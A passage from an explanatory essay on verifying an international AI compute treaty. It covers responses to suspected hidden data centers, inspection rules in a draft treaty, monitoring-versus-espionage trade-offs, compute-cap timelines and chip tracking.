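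When a hidden site is suspected, a closer investigation can clear an innocent state because it produces new evidence. Switching off the declared data centers would not stop a secret one, so it would make more sense for the government to switch off the flagged building until inspectors arrived. A cryptocurrency mine could shut down with fairly little harm, but a hospital could not. A partial penalty is the riskiest of these steps, because it punishes a state before anyone knows whether it cheated. The paper includes it to deter states from committing many violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

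### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can correct mistakes that satellite images can't. Once inside, they can immediately tell a cold store from a data center, and they can tell a data center from a cryptocurrency mine by looking at the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the suspected state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call. The state that requested the visit and the state receiving it both approve the inspectors. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year. Twenty visits would cover only 2% of the 1,000 false alerts in the worldwide search, but nearly all of the 23 reports that reached leaders after analysts had sorted the alerts.

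A serious weakness of the draft is that the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China or the United States could block inspections of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may be reluctant to use even a strong right to inspect.

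A state's refusal to cooperate would also be hard to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that monitors could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear nonproliferation. But a state might refuse because the flagged building is a secret military site with no AI chips. Limiting what inspectors see would make the presumption fairer, since an innocent state would have less reason to refuse. For example, the host state could cover unrelated equipment and let inspectors report only how many AI chips they found.

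Inspections also depend on knowing where to look, so the paper treats them, along with satellite images, only as supplements to its six main layers of verification. Three layers are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

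Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking an alert, because builders, suppliers and maintenance workers know things about a building that can't be seen from above. The paper suggests that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the monitors control. Every visit would last the same time, so an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Some tips would be false, particularly if there were a reward, so monitors would pay only after confirming the information. Monitors might still learn nothing if the staff were loyal and carefully chosen.

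### Better monitoring is also better spying

All these exchanges between governments give the monitoring state more information, and Daley argues that this could make an agreement harder to reach. Software that detects a prohibited training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitored state would also have to consider what better software could reveal from the stored data years later.

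When better AI analysis makes a state more afraid of spying, the state restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can therefore leave less room for agreement, even if it also catches more cheating. The Soviet Union's worries about inspections in 1963 were a simpler version of the same problem.

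Daley first proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else, which Daley calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test a system before it is used to see how much information it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Daley admits that researchers have shown how to limit such leaks only in six narrow tasks, and that whether this would work against a hostile state remains conjecture. No such rule could limit what intelligence agencies infer from their own satellites and spies.

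Filtering should be easier for a suspected hidden site than for the case Daley analyzes, an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. The main question at a flagged warehouse is whether it contains AI chips, which can be answered yes or no. If inspectors find chips, they may also need to know what the chips have been doing. For that, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data center whose equipment both sides have checked. It could examine confidential records and release only the result. They think it could be ready after a few years of serious work.

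The draft by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives, including inspection results. Only the inspectors' discretion would therefore limit what the two governments see.

Daley's second answer is to test doubts jointly. Suppose a critic says that a state could hide 10,000 chips in an aluminum smelter. A panel that both sides trusted would test the claim using assumptions both sides had agreed on beforehand. It would disclose its funding, have others repeat the work, and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. It could keep the details secret to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat. The panel could also find out how often ordinary smelters trigger a false alert.

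These measures are meant to slow the cycle of fear and uncertainty, though Daley doesn't expect them to end it. They would fail if either side distrusted the panel, and tests can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. But a government that had already seen tests of the smelter theory would have less reason to panic when software flagged a smelter.

### Are the procedures fast enough?

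The times for internal review and new images below are rough assumptions. The others come from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Second team and innocent explanation | 1 to 3 days |
| New commercial image | Hours, or several days with cloud |
| Other government acknowledges the question | Up to 36 hours |
| Other government explains | Up to 5 days from the question |
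| Council decides on an inspection | No deadline |
| Inspectors get in | Up to 24 hours from the decision |

If a government waits for the full explanation and then asks for a visit, the procedure takes at least six days, plus the time the Council takes to deliberate. Scher and colleagues also calculate how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed their cap of 10²⁴ operations. They assume the chips run at 50% of their top speed and use less precise arithmetic, so their times are 40% of those given earlier. The last column applies the same assumptions to the higher cap of 10²⁷.

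| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to pass 10²⁴ | Time to pass 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |

Under the higher cap, even a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave time for every step. Under the lower cap, six days would be enough only for clusters of fewer than about 2,000, which satellites can't reliably find. A cluster of 10,000, which they might find, would exceed the cap in 28 hours. If a government skipped the question and asked for an inspection as soon as training began, the Council would have about four hours to decide.

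These comparisons are somewhat too pessimistic, because monitors who noticed a new data center under construction could ask about it long before the chips arrived. A late inspection might still be useful, since passing the cap doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous model. But Daley points out that if monitors discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

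The draft treaty also permits "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, when there is "credible evidence" of a serious violation. These are meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, but a government can skip those measures in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action only afterward. The draft does not specify how probable a violation must be for the evidence to count as credible. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can force them to. Because 10,000 chips can exceed the cap in 28 hours, a frightened government could easily treat every alert as an emergency.

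### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Monitors would need to search much less if they knew where the chips were. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory until someone installed it in a declared data center. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips and update their inventories at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until monitors certified that they had been destroyed, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it. Factories that monitors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

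*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favors following chips from owner to owner, using inspections, cameras and identification marks that are hard to fake.

If monitors track AI chips and can account for every one, a warehouse can't contain a secret AI cluster, however suspicious its cooling looks. Tracking makes real violations rarer, so a government can reasonably ignore more alerts from images. When tracking itself raises an alert, monitors also have more to investigate: a serial number, a last known location and an owner they can question.

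The main gap is existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Suppose a million H100-equivalents were missing when the agreement began and 30% of the remainder wore out each year. After two years, 490,000 would be left. But Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the remaining chips could do what 4.4 million could have done at the start.

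Tracking would also produce false alarms. In a register of 20 million chips, errors in one of every 10,000 entries would make 2,000 chips appear missing, enough for 125 of the largest clusters the draft allows outside monitored sites. But inspectors could often resolve such an error by counting the chips in a server rack, without visiting a secret military building.

Monitors would still have to look for secret chip factories. There should be far fewer candidates than for hidden data centers, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories rely on. But China's own supply chain already produces some AI chips, so the tracking system would have to include its factories from the start.
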